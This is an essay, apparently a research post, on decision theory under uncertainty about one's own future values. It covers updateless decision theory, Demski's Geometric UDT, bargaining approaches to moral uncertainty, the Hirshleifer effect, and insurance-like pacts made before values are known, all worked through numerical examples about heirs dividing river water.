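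She could instead use the frequency of values among people like her, if she can say who those people are. The same contributor warned that when an agent is behind the *veil*, meaning it doesn't know which value hypothesis is true of it, the values it expects to have may not match the values that agents actually have. She could also forecast her own reflection from what she knows about herself. This is probably the most sensible method, but it uses the self-knowledge she was supposed to set aside under near-ignorance.

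Soto thinks nobody has a privileged way to assign priors over an agent's future values, and he worries about the effects of a bad prior. An agent that maximizes expected utility while uncertain of its values can be "mugged" by a hypothesis under which it cares enormously about something easy to get. Even a very unlikely hypothesis of this kind can dominate the expected utility calculation. Soto thinks that insisting a sensible agent never has such extreme beliefs only hides the problem in the theory of belief formation. Ngo replied that an agent should sometimes, but not always, make sacrifices for values it might have had. He thought it would be nuts to hand everything to someone who wants to maximize pain just because pain turned out to be easier to make than pleasure. That seems right, but he doesn't offer a rule for deciding when an agent should make these sacrifices.

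It is also doubtful whether someone choosing with so little knowledge is still the heir. Another forum contributor describes forgetting as turning into a different, more ignorant agent, so deciding how much to forget means deciding whose policy to follow. On this view, the original agent chooses an adviser based on what the adviser is like, before seeing the advice, and then follows it. An adviser who knows too little can't work out a good policy and may not retain any recognizable version of the original agent's preferences.

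This limits how far back the heir can usefully go. She can take advice from a version of herself who doesn't know whether she will love farming, but she has little reason to take it from someone who doesn't share her wish to act on what she would care about after reflection, since that wish was what made the procedure hers.

### Values as the result of a computation

The heir also needs credences about facts that follow from what she has already specified but that she hasn't worked out. Suppose her value-learning procedure is a faithful copy of her that thinks about the valley for ten years. Once she has specified the copy and everything it will see, its conclusion follows, much as the millionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. She can be unsure of that digit without lacking any information about the world, because she hasn't done the calculation.

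Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A prior over idealized values therefore has to include probabilities for logical facts that the agent hasn't worked out. It also has to assign some probability to logical impossibilities. If the copy would conclude "farming", no consistent world exists in which the same copy, seeing the same things, concludes "wild river".

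Pretending not to know a logical fact can be harder than pretending not to have seen how a coin landed. Ngo contrasts two facts that a mugger might use in place of the coin toss: whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, and whether there are infinitely many primes. A person could forget the digit and keep everything else she knows. But her knowledge about primes is tied to much of the other mathematics she knows, so it isn't clear what she would believe without it. A mugger who wants payment based on what she would have done if there were finitely many primes must first define that case in a way she accepts as fair. Ngo finds paying less tempting until the mugger has done so.

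Deep values are probably more like the primes example than the digit example. The heir can imagine not knowing whether she prefers orchards to waterfalls, but if she tries to imagine not knowing whether broken promises matter to her, she loses much of what she would use to think about contracts.

In the discussion of an essay by Soto, a contributor made a proposal that avoids most of these difficulties. Agents should be updateless about observations but should update on computations. Such an agent keeps to its policy whatever it observes, but may choose again in light of the results of its own reasoning. The contributor argued that this rule never discourages clear thinking, so commitment races would end reasonably, and that it still allows agents to cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. The rule does badly when a mugger bets on mathematical facts instead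 of coins, but the contributor expected such cases to be rare and thought an agent could often handle them by binding itself in some other way.

An agent with open values loses a lot under this rule, though. Suppose the heir commits to refusing threats while she gives even odds to being a farmer, then reflects and concludes that she is one. If her reflection counts as a computation, she may now choose again with q equal to 1. Keeping the commitment would then only lose her 5 units, so she drops it. A company that can foresee this will threaten her from the start, and she loses the 7.5 units that the commitment was worth. She could prevent this with a legally binding contract, but then the contract would hold her to the commitment, rather than her decision theory.

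Soto gave two replies to the proposal. The first, which he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that no sharp line separates computational from empirical information. He conceded that this might not matter in practice if all sufficiently advanced agents happened to draw the line in the same place. The contributor didn't see why the line would be blurry, since one can define an agent that is updateless about whatever comes through its observation channel and updates on whatever it calculates internally.

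That definition is clear enough for a digit of pi that the agent works out for itself, but less clear for the heir. Her verdict comes from ten years of watching floods and harvests and thinking about them. Under the rule, she should reopen the policy for the part she reasoned out but not for the part she saw, and she could hardly separate the two.

Soto's second reply is that other agents may not respect the line. If he were sure that everyone else would forgo the advantage of committing before they had thought, he would too. But agents may start from different priors and commit before their beliefs converge. An agent that updates on its reasoning then faces opponents who decided not to. He also doubted the separate binding device, because the agent would have to choose that commitment before thinking much and might well choose badly.

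The contributor accepted that the rule would sometimes lose value, and asked for a realistic bargaining case in which being updateless about logic helps. The heir's threat is such a case if the company can learn her policy before anyone knows what she will conclude. I doubt this is often possible, but it is more likely with an institution that publishes its rules, or a program whose code others can read, than with a private landowner.

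### Putting rival values on one scale

Philosophers of moral uncertainty have worked on the scale problem for some time. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act, and the theories may score her options in units that nobody knows how to compare. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) compare two ways of handling this in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

The most popular approach is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a score. The person multiplies each score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option, as she would if she were unsure about the weather. This requires a way to compare scores across theories. One way is to rescale each theory's scores so that they all have the same spread, for example the same distance between the best option and the worst.

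An option that nobody would choose can then change the decision. In one example, Abdullah has four grant applications and is torn between the view that only humans matter and the view that all sentient creatures do.

| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
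| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat research, both columns have a range of 10. At even odds, eradicating the disease has the highest expected score, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.5 for the cash. Adding the rat research increases the first column's range to 70, so the differences among the other three applications in that column count for less. Cash now scores about 0.93 and eradication about 0.91, so Abdullah switches to cash because of an application he was never going to fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can avoid this by measuring the range only over options on the *Pareto frontier*, which are those he can't improve on according to one theory without making things worse according to another.

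Their alternative is to treat the theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, which comes from economics, and selects the option a that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ(a) is the score of option a under theory i, pᵢ is the person's credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the theory's score for the *disagreement point*, the outcome if there is no agreement. Tripling all of one theory's scores multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same option wins and the formula needs no exchange rate between theories. The result also doesn't depend on how finely the heir divides her hypotheses. If she splits farming into orchards and dairy, and both rank her options identically, the two exponents add up to the original one.

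The formula tends to favour compromises. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and disagreement scores (0, 0). The middle option wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a related idea using the analogy of a parliament. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also develops a related idea, in which agents for each theory receive a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it and then bargain.

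### What the bargaining approach gets wrong

The person no longer needs an exchange rate, but she does need a disagreement point. When two companies negotiate, this is usually what happens if they walk away. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so they have no such outcome, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes. The disagreement point could combine the worst available score under each theory. It could be a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. Or it could be whatever happens if she does nothing.

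The choice among these can outweigh her credences. Suppose she is 99 percent sure of one theory and 1 percent sure of another, and each theory scores a different option 1 and the other 0. If disagreement scores 0 under the unlikely theory and −200 under the likely one, the formula selects the option that scores 1 under the unlikely theory. Disagreement is so much worse under the likely theory that this theory has almost no bargaining power.

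That result is an example of fanaticism, in which a theory the person barely believes decides what she does. Expected choiceworthiness leads to fanaticism more often. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to helping them, because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Soto's worry about being mugged by unlikely values is similar. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the bargaining approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though not immune, and they aren't certain that fanaticism is always a mistake.

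They are more troubled by how the bargaining approach depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, on which the donation matters more, and to a common-sense morality, on which the killing matters more.

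| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second is the common-sense score. If Jenny treats the two choices as one problem, the bargain is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. If she takes them one at a time, using the worst available scores as the disagreement point, the bargain is to flip a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then zero under both theories.

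The heir would have the same difficulty if she negotiated her contract clause by clause. In principle an updateless agent avoids it by choosing one policy for every situation it might face, which is the largest problem it could bargain over. But nobody can work out a policy for everything, so the agent has to reduce the problem to a manageable size. How it does this affects the answer, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no way to do it that isn't arbitrary.

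Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the bargaining approach treats coin flips. Many people who are torn between two charities feel drawn to splitting their money, and the approach can recommend this even when each theory counts every dollar equally. But it rates a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one charity or the other just as highly, because the expected score under each theory is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would accept the coin toss. They tentatively concluded that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better, but they had softened this by the time of publication. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether the bargaining approach or expected choiceworthiness is superior.

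### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* brings this kind of bargaining into updateless decision theory. Demski meant it to make explicit some ideas from *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK about agents that revise their priors when they think of new possibilities.

The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses, such as "humans value puppies" and "humans value rainbows". It then works out what it would do if it were updateful, and takes that policy, π₀, as the default outcome. Finally it looks for the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses h, of

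E[U | π, h] − E[U | π₀, h],

which is the amount by which π improves on the default if h is true. In a second version, the agent also weights each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the result depend less on how it divided the prior.

The updateful default gives Demski an answer to the question that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left open. Under that policy, a hypothesis has more control in situations where it becomes more probable. Demski mentions that the agent could do this by maximizing expected utility with its updated probabilities, or by picking a hypothesis at random with those probabilities and acting on it. The two methods coincide when the agent learns the truth for certain but can differ when the evidence is mixed, so an agent using this default must still choose between them.

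The agent must also explicitly require that a policy do no worse than the default under any hypothesis. A reader noticed that if a policy does worse than the default under two hypotheses, the two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so an agent that followed the formula literally could prefer a policy that does badly under both.

Demski's example leaves nothing to bargain over when both hypotheses count both worlds equally. The default, making what humans value, scores 90 and 100. Puppies and rainbows are each worth the same in either world, and making more of one means making fewer of the other, so nothing improves on the default for one hypothesis without hurting the other. The best available product is therefore zero. Trading worlds also scores 90 and 100, so the formula can't distinguish it from the default. The system will serve the values it discovers if it keeps to the default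 in a tie, which is a sensible convention but not part of the formula.

### A case with something to trade

Changing the payoffs makes a trade between the hypotheses possible. Suppose that if humans value puppies, a universe of puppies is worth 90 in the puppy world and 150 in the rainbow world. If humans value rainbows, a universe of rainbows is worth 300 in the puppy world and 200 in the rainbow world. Under either hypothesis, what happens in both worlds matters, and the two worlds are equally likely.

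| Policy | Score if humans value puppies | Score if humans value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Always make puppies | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Make what humans value (the default) | 90 | 200 | 145 |
| Make what humans don't value | 150 | 300 | 225 |

An ordinary updateless system makes only rainbows, for an expected value of 250. Geometric UDT rules out that policy because it scores 0 under the puppy hypothesis, where the default scores 90. It chooses instead to make rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world. This improves on the default by 60 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, for a product of 6,000. Allowing the system to divide a world between puppies and rainbows doesn't change the answer. The rule against losses is also needed to exclude making nothing, which would lose 90 and 200 and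 so give a higher product of 18,000.

The bargain also protects hypotheses that the system thinks are unlikely. Suppose the system gives the puppy hypothesis only a 10 percent chance, uses the probability-weighted bargain, and can divide worlds. It will then fill the puppy world with rainbows and about 69 percent of the rainbow world with puppies. That scores 103.5 under the puppy hypothesis and 362 under the rainbow hypothesis, both still above the default.

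Under the same method, the heir would not commit to refusing threats if that were her only commitment, because it leaves her 5 units worse off as a farmer. She could make it as part of a package. Suppose the company offers low prices for water because it knows she would accept them as a lover of wild rivers. Promising to hold out for higher prices would leave her 3 units worse off if she loves the wild river and 10 units better off if she is a farmer. Together, the two commitments gain her 5 units as a farmer and 17 as a lover of wild rivers. If she were 90 percent confident that she is a farmer, she would make only the promise about prices if she maximized expected utility, but both commitments if she bargained between her hypotheses.

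### Honest and fair priors

Demski calls the probabilities the agent actually believes its *honest prior*. In the variant these are one half each, and the bargain is a mistake under that prior because its expected value is 225 when 250 is available. But a policy on the Pareto frontier always maximizes expected utility under some set of weights, by the complete class theorems. Demski calls the weights that would justify the bargain a *fair prior*.

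Let w be the weight on the puppy hypothesis. The bargain beats making only rainbows when 150w + 300(1 − w) is greater than 500(1 − w), so w must be above 4/7. It beats making only puppies when the same sum is greater than 240w, so w must be below 10/13. The bargain therefore beats both alternatives for any w between roughly 0.57 and 0.77. Weighting each hypothesis by how much an extra unit raises the product at the bargain gives w = 5/8, because the increase is proportional to 1/60 under the puppy hypothesis and 1/100 under the rainbow hypothesis.

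A system that uses a fair prior acts as if humans probably valued puppies, although it believes the chances are even. The name could mislead, because a fair prior isn't a belief. Multiplying all the puppy numbers by 10 would leave the bargain unchanged, but the weights on puppies that justify it would drop to somewhere between 2/17 and 1/4. A fair prior combines probability with an exchange rate between the hypotheses. That rate follows from the default and from what each hypothesis could gain, so nobody has to supply it.

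### Whether the bargain serves the true values

The reader who thought the system should always make rainbows would presumably say the same here, since the bargain gives up 25 units of expected value. The defence of bargaining is that it does better by humans' true values, whatever they are. Demski compares this defence to the approach of statisticians who assume a true but unknown frequency and look for methods with guarantees about it.

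In the variant, the guarantee does hold against the updateful policy, because 150 is more than 90 and 300 is more than 200. As in the original example, it doesn't hold against making only rainbows. Demski seemed to see the reader's point in an earlier draft, left below the final reply, which said that the case for tying a system's values to ours assumes that our values don't extend to other worlds.

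The bargain looks better to someone who distrusts the numbers. If the puppy scores should have been twice as high, the bargain has an expected value of 300 and making only rainbows still has 250, so an ordinary updateless system would choose the bargain too. Since nobody knows how to set the scale, giving up 25 units to avoid depending on it could be reasonable. An agent that is confident of both its odds and its scale doesn't have this reason to give them up.

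The bargain can also go badly wrong if the designers misjudge whether people care about worlds other than their own. In the puppy world, the system fills the universe with rainbows, although people there value puppies. All 150 units of their score come from puppies in another world, which may not even be possible if the question of what humans value is a logical one. People whose values extend to that world benefit from the trade. People who care only about puppies in their own world get nothing, where the default would have given them 90. The prior therefore has to be right about how far people's values extend under each hypothesis, as well as how likely each hypothesis is.

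### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

Geometric UDT also fails when the prior contains two hypotheses under which humans want exactly opposite things. Suppose the designers add two more hypotheses to the variant: that humans want as many bells ringing as possible, and that they want as few as possible. Trading puppies for rainbows still gains 60 and 100 under the original hypotheses, but if it doesn't affect the bells, it gains nothing under the new ones. The product of the gains is then 60 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0, which is no better than the default. Ringing more bells would produce a gain under one new hypothesis only by producing a loss under the other. Weighting by probability doesn't help either, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. In reply to a reader's question, Demski confirmed that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this failure.

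This case is fairly easy to fix. The agent can leave out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain, and require only that such a hypothesis lose nothing. The puppies and rainbows then swap places as before.

The repair doesn't work when every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common when a system gets its hypotheses by machine learning. Any change that improves the outcome under one hypothesis then worsens it under another, so no policy improves on the default under all of them, and the system acts updatefully. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, broad enough to include human values with very high probability, and bargaining only among its members. The designers would have to choose the members before they knew which hypothesis was true, and any hypothesis they left out would lose the protection the bargain was meant to provide.

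## Agreements made before values are known, and whether they hold

Bargaining can happen between two agents as well as between value hypotheses within one agent. If neither agent knows what it values yet, the two may reach an agreement that neither could get once they know. While both are ignorant, each can insure the other against turning out to have values that take a lot of resources to satisfy.

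### A pact between two undecided heirs

Suppose the heir's cousin inherited the opposite bank of the river on the same day, and the two have to divide 100 units of water a year. Each has an even chance of turning out *expansive* or *modest*, independently of the other. An expansive party's utility is its share divided by 100, so 50 units are worth 0.5 and 90 are worth 0.9. A modest party's utility is 1 if it gets 50 units or more, and 0.9 if it gets only 10.

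The heir and her cousin could agree to split the water equally whatever they learn. She would then get 0.5 if she is expansive and 1 if she is modest, which is 0.75 in expectation. Or they could sign a pact to split the water equally if they turn out alike and give 90 units to the expansive party if they differ. The four possible combinations are equally likely and worth 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 to her, so she expects 0.825, as does her cousin. Both expect to gain because, when they differ, the pact moves 40 units from the modest party, who loses 0.1, to the expansive party, who gains 0.4, and neither yet knows which they will be.

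| What the heir knows about herself | Equal split | Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Only the even odds | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| She is expansive | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| She is modest | 1 | 0.95 |

If she learned that she was modest before signing, she would refuse, because the pact would lower her expected utility from 1 to 0.95. The cousin couldn't change her mind by offering better terms, because an equal split already gives a modest party all it can use. She would accept only an agreement that always left her at least 50 units. An expansive partner can't get more than 50 from such an agreement, so the pact yields a gain only if they sign it before learning their values.

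Whether the pact is worth signing also depends on how the two kinds of utility compare. The pact raises an expansive party's expected utility by 0.2 and lowers a modest party's by 0.05. If the heir is equally likely to turn out expansive or modest, she should sign as long as a unit of modest utility counts less than four times as much as a unit of expansive utility. If it counts for more, she should insist on an equal split, even though she has no idea which values she has.

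### How information destroys insurance

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described the same kind of loss in markets, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 bushels if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the reverse is true for another. Both summers are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of bushels he gets. If they agree in spring to share equally, each is sure of 50 bushels and a utility of about 7.07. If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to share. Each then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of 25 bushels. Each farmer would therefore give up as many as 25 of his 50 bushels to delay the forecast until after they had agreed.

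Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. The farmers already face a risk from the weather, and the news adds a risk about who will be rich. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to either farmer, because the news changes what the other will agree to.

This conclusion holds for pure exchange, in which people can only swap what they have. If they can also produce things, public news helps them invest in the right ones, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) models both effects in one economy. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but stops them from trading the risk of those shocks with one another. When trading risk is the better protection, information makes society worse off even if it is free and precise.

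Learning about one's values also has both effects. If the heirs learned their values first, each could plant the right crops or none. If that was worth more than 0.075 to each of them, they would do better to learn first than to sign and never learn. But they can have both benefits by signing first and learning afterwards. Hirshleifer found the same for markets, where people who have already traded to the positions they want have no reason to fear news that is useless for production.

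He also distinguished public news from private news. In his main numerical example, everyone starts with the same goods, so public news about the future changes nobody's holdings and expected utility stays at 9.537. But one person who secretly learns the truth can trade at the old prices and raise his expected utility to 10.21, while everyone else loses. An heir who has already worked out his values and keeps quiet about it could gain from the other heirs in the same way.

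### Before and after each party knows

Whether the pact counts as an improvement depends on when one judges it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and whether they allow for people's incentives to misreport what they know. The pact is better for both heirs when judged before either knows their own values. Once each heir knows only their own values, the pact is better for an expansive heir and worse for a modest one, so neither arrangement is better for everyone.

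Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example in which everyone votes to reject a rule that was efficient even allowing for those incentives. They call a rule *durable* if it can resist this kind of rejection. How well the pact lasts depends on its exit clause. If either heir can leave alone, a modest one will, and the insurance is gone. If both must agree to cancel, they will do so only when both are modest, because an expansive heir expects 0.7 under the pact and 0.5 without it. Cancelling then changes nothing, because the pact already gives two modest heirs an equal split.

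*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules: A Reformulation* (Crawford, 1985) studies how the timing of commitment limits what people can achieve by contract. Some argue that people who agree on a procedure before they observe their private information can reach a result that is efficient given their incentives. People who negotiate afterwards may do worse because they reveal information as they bargain. For example, if the cousin argues hard for an equal split, he more or less tells the heir that he is modest. Crawford shows that under at least one set of rules for choosing the procedure, late contracting can achieve as much as early contracting. This doesn't help the heirs if either can always fall back on an equal split, since a modest party will then never settle for less.

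Signing early doesn't make the heirs honest, though. Suppose the cousin finds that he is modest. If he admits it, he gets 50 units or 10, and his expected utility is 0.95. If he says he is expansive, he gets 50 or 90, and his utility is 1 either way. The heir can reason in the same way, and if both always claim to be expansive, they split the water equally every year and gain nothing from the pact. So the pact as written works only if they can verify each other's values, and it is hard to see how they could, since those values come from years of private reflection.

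They could instead change the terms so that no one gains by lying. Roger Myerson's lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website describes a coordination mechanism as a plan for how decisions should depend on what people report. It also discusses the revelation principle, by which anything people can achieve in equilibrium under any mechanism, they can also achieve under one that makes honest reporting each person's best choice.

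The heirs can deter lying by agreeing to toss a coin for all 100 units if both claim to be expansive. An expansive party doesn't mind, because an even chance of 100 units is worth 0.5 to it, the same as 50 units for certain. A modest party that lies now risks getting nothing. If getting nothing is worth 0 to it and the other party is honest, lying gives it an expected value of 0.75, while honesty still gives it 0.95. Each heir still expects 0.825 from the pact as a whole. The coin toss deters lying as long as a modest party values getting nothing at less than 0.8, so it fails if that party hardly needs the water.

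Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, consider a club that designs its constitution before its members' future preferences are settled and applies it afterwards. They study procedures with several stages, so that members can respond to one another's actions. These procedures rely on the members knowing one another's preferences by the time they are used, even if no court could confirm them. Neighbours who have watched each other farm for ten years might well know enough, but a mining company dealing with the heir by letter probably wouldn't.

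### Imposed ignorance and real ignorance

The idea of choosing before knowing who one will be is old in political philosophy. John Harsanyi imagined someone judging societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them, and argued that she would choose the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls put the parties to his social contract behind a veil of ignorance, but he didn't let them use such probabilities, and he thought they would give priority to the worst off. Harsanyi's rule favors the pact because it raises average utility from 0.75 to 0.825. A rule based only on the worse-placed type's utility also favors the pact, because it raises an expansive party's utility from 0.5 to 0.7. Both results depend on the two types' utilities being on the same scale.

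Demski and colleagues remark that updateless decision theory can be thought of as utilitarian welfare maximization applied to one's possible selves. That makes it look a lot like Harsanyi's view. But Harsanyi and Rawls impose ignorance, for the sake of fairness, on people who in fact know who they are. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) explain in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that Rawls's veil keeps people from using knowledge to favor themselves. Rawls admitted that he wanted to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". The heirs' ignorance isn't set to produce a desired result, and they sign because each expects to gain.

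Like the heirs, David Gauthier's bargainers care only about their own gain, but they know who they are and what advantages they have. Two of them wouldn't sign the pact, because a modest one would already know that it had nothing to gain. The heirs know less about themselves than Gauthier's bargainers do, but more than Rawls's.

Real ignorance can also be unequal. Let q be the heir's probability that she is expansive and p her probability that the cousin is. Her expected gain from the pact is

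0.4q(1 − p) − 0.1(1 − q)p.

She should therefore sign if she puts her own odds of being expansive at more than a quarter of the cousin's. If she gives herself an even chance, she should sign unless she is at least 80 percent sure that he is expansive.

The cousin makes the same calculation with his own probabilities, which may differ. If each is 70 percent confident of being expansive and thinks the other is only 30 percent likely to be, each expects to gain about 0.19 rather than 0.075. They can't both be right, so part of the pact is a bet. Hirshleifer compares such cases to horse racing, which people pay for because each owner is convinced his own horse is faster. The pact would still benefit both heirs if the true odds were even, but with other mistaken priors, one of them could give up water for very little in return.

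The heir should be more worried that the cousin secretly knows his own values. He would then sign if he is expansive and refuse if he is modest, so his willingness to sign would be evidence that he is expansive. Against a partner who is certainly expansive, she expects 0.7 from the pact, less than the 0.75 she would get from an equal split. But if each of them is equally likely to be expansive or modest, she should still sign as long as she thinks there is less than a 75 percent chance that he already knows.

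Parties behind an imposed veil can also work out who they are from the options they are given. Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a case in which the first generation can either save for a second generation or consume everything and leave no descendants. The parties have to choose a principle for this case. If they believe that their choice causes the principle to govern society, they can reason that the second generation's existence depends on what they choose, while their own doesn't. They must then belong to the first generation, so they will choose to save nothing.

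Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this by having the parties treat their choice only as evidence about which principle governs society. A party that chooses saving then learns that it may belong to the richer second generation, which is good news. They argue that parties who reason this way, and who also meet a condition on sequential choices, will arrive at a form of average utilitarianism.

One proposal would give merely possible people a place behind the veil. An objection is that this lets people who will never exist help write principles that will never govern them. A modest heir could object to the pact on similar grounds, since it makes her give up water partly for the sake of an expansive self who never came to be. Contract theories of this kind give her no reason to hand over the water, because they assume that everyone complies with the principles the parties choose.

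### Why the later self should comply

Suppose the heir learns that she is modest and the cousin learns that he is expansive. She now owes him 40 of her 50 units, and handing them over will leave her 0.1 worse off. She would do it if she would otherwise forfeit a deposit worth more than 0.1 to her. Without a deposit or a court to enforce the agreement, she needs some other reason to keep it.

A resolute chooser can reply that she adopted the pact because it was the best plan available to her, and that keeping it is part of the plan. The cousin also accepted a real risk that he would be the one to pay. This reply is good for someone who signed the pact, but much weaker for someone who only would have signed if asked.

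A critic of Gauthier uses an example to distinguish making a commitment from merely having had good reason to make one. An eccentric offers ten million dollars to anyone who will acquire, for four hours, a disposition to tear out a handful of hair on hearing the word "Eureka!". Taking the offer is sensible. People may disagree about whether someone who took the money has a reason to tear out her hair. But someone who turned the offer down has no such reason when her roommate shouts "Eureka!" over a jigsaw puzzle, even though she should have accepted. A person who acted on every commitment that would have been worth making in some situation could be bound to do almost anything. A rule such as Meacham's avoids this by ranking strategies using one fixed set of initial credences, though the rule must then specify which set.

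In Ngo's example of a trade between two agents, one agent never agreed to the trade. Lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard to make in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. A paperclip-maximizer in L meets a lollipop-maximizer, which explains that, before learning which world they were in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-maximizers in P, provided that they gave it all of theirs in L. It now asks for the paperclip-maximizer's resources.

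Suppose each agent can make ten lollipops or one paperclip in world L, and one lollipop or ten paperclips in world P, and the two worlds are equally likely. Without a trade, the paperclip-maximizer makes one paperclip in L and ten in P, for an average of 5.5. With a trade, there are no paperclips in L and 20 in P, for an average of 10. An updateless paperclip-maximizer therefore makes lollipops in L, provided that what the lollipop-maximizer does in P really depends on this. Ngo offered the case in reply to Soto's worry about being mugged by values one might have had, and thought that making lollipops for the other agent was basically equivalent to being mugged in this way.

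The two cases look alike in an expected-utility calculation, but they differ in who benefits. In the first, the paperclip-maximizer exists in both worlds and cares about paperclips in both, so it gains from the trade by its own standards. The lollipop-maximizer gains too, and nobody has to compare the value of a lollipop with that of a paperclip. In the second, a single agent values paperclips but might have valued lollipops. If it makes lollipops in L, no lollipop-lover is there to receive them, because its lollipop-loving self exists only where its paperclip-loving self doesn't. The sacrifice helps that other self only if that self's values extend to worlds in which it never existed.

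### Insurance that arrives too late

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) rejects universal agreements of this second kind, in which agents would honor a bargain among all the values any possible agent might have had. He argues that an existing agent can't profit from a deal with agents that don't exist.

Armstrong's argument starts from the usual reason for changing one's decision theory: an agent that expects to meet a predictor will rewrite itself in advance because it will earn more money that way. If an agent first thinks about counterfactual mugging when it hears that it has lost the coin toss, Armstrong thinks it was lucky not to have committed to paying and has no profit motive for doing so now. He compares it to an agent whose payment depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. For a moment the agent doesn't know and could perhaps commit itself to paying, but Armstrong thinks it should just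 do the multiplication.

A reasonable agent can usually rewrite itself early enough, but it can't do so before it exists. Armstrong imagines a being who tells you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different and stupid values. If someone had simulated both versions of you beforehand, the two simulations could have made a deal, and both would have had good reason to. You have no such reason, because you have had your values since you began to exist. Armstrong calls such a deal never-existence insurance and says it always arrives too late.

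He allows some exceptions. Agreeing may benefit you if you can't tell whether you are the simulation, or if a large network of agents will enforce the bargain. If worlds in which you never existed are real, and you care about what happens in them, you can also trade with their inhabitants as you would with anyone else you can't reach.

This objection doesn't defeat the pact between the heirs. Both of them exist before they know what they want from the river, so they can insure themselves during that time, and Armstrong's reasoning gives them a motive to do it soon. The objection is stronger against an agent that already knows its values and asks what it would have signed in ignorance, and against one that imagines being more ignorant than it ever was. The heir was once unsure whether she would want to farm, but she may never have been unsure whether promises matter, in which case she never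 had a chance to insure herself against not caring about them.

The objection also assumes that an agent should carry out its side of the deal only if it gains by its present standards. A defender of updateless choice can reply that this begs the question, since that approach evaluates policies from the prior and doesn't guarantee a gain afterwards. Armstrong anticipates this reply. He says that even if an abstract argument showed that an ideal agent should accept the deal, an agent that had declined would have no reason to change its mind, and that humans aren't ideal agents of that kind anyway.

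### Cooperation with distant agents

If an agent's partner actually exists, the agent can have a reason to cooperate even after it knows its own values. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* builds on a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and have to reply without communicating. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but whatever the others do, a player earns more by defecting.

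But the letter also explains that the players think alike about strange problems like this one. If one of them cooperates, she should expect more of the others to cooperate too. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff for her if it raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It appeals to evidential decision theorists, but a causal decision theorist will defect because her choice doesn't affect anyone else's.

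Oesterheld considers agents in distant parts of a very large universe, who can never meet. He imagines one that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can gain 1 unit by reducing suffering further, or produce 100 units for distant agents with other values by creating a happy society with art and science. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art and interesting things has already made its world very interesting, and could relieve a great deal of suffering there while giving up little of what it values. If the two reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence of the other's. Oesterheld concludes that such agents should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which again raises the problem of putting those functions on a common scale.

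The argument needs no explicit agreement, and its agents already know what they value. The agent that benefits doesn't have to be able to return the favor, because the generous agent may correlate with others who can help it. But the argument requires a universe with enough similar reasoners who care about what happens far away, and it gives the heir no reason to favor an expansive self who doesn't exist anywhere.

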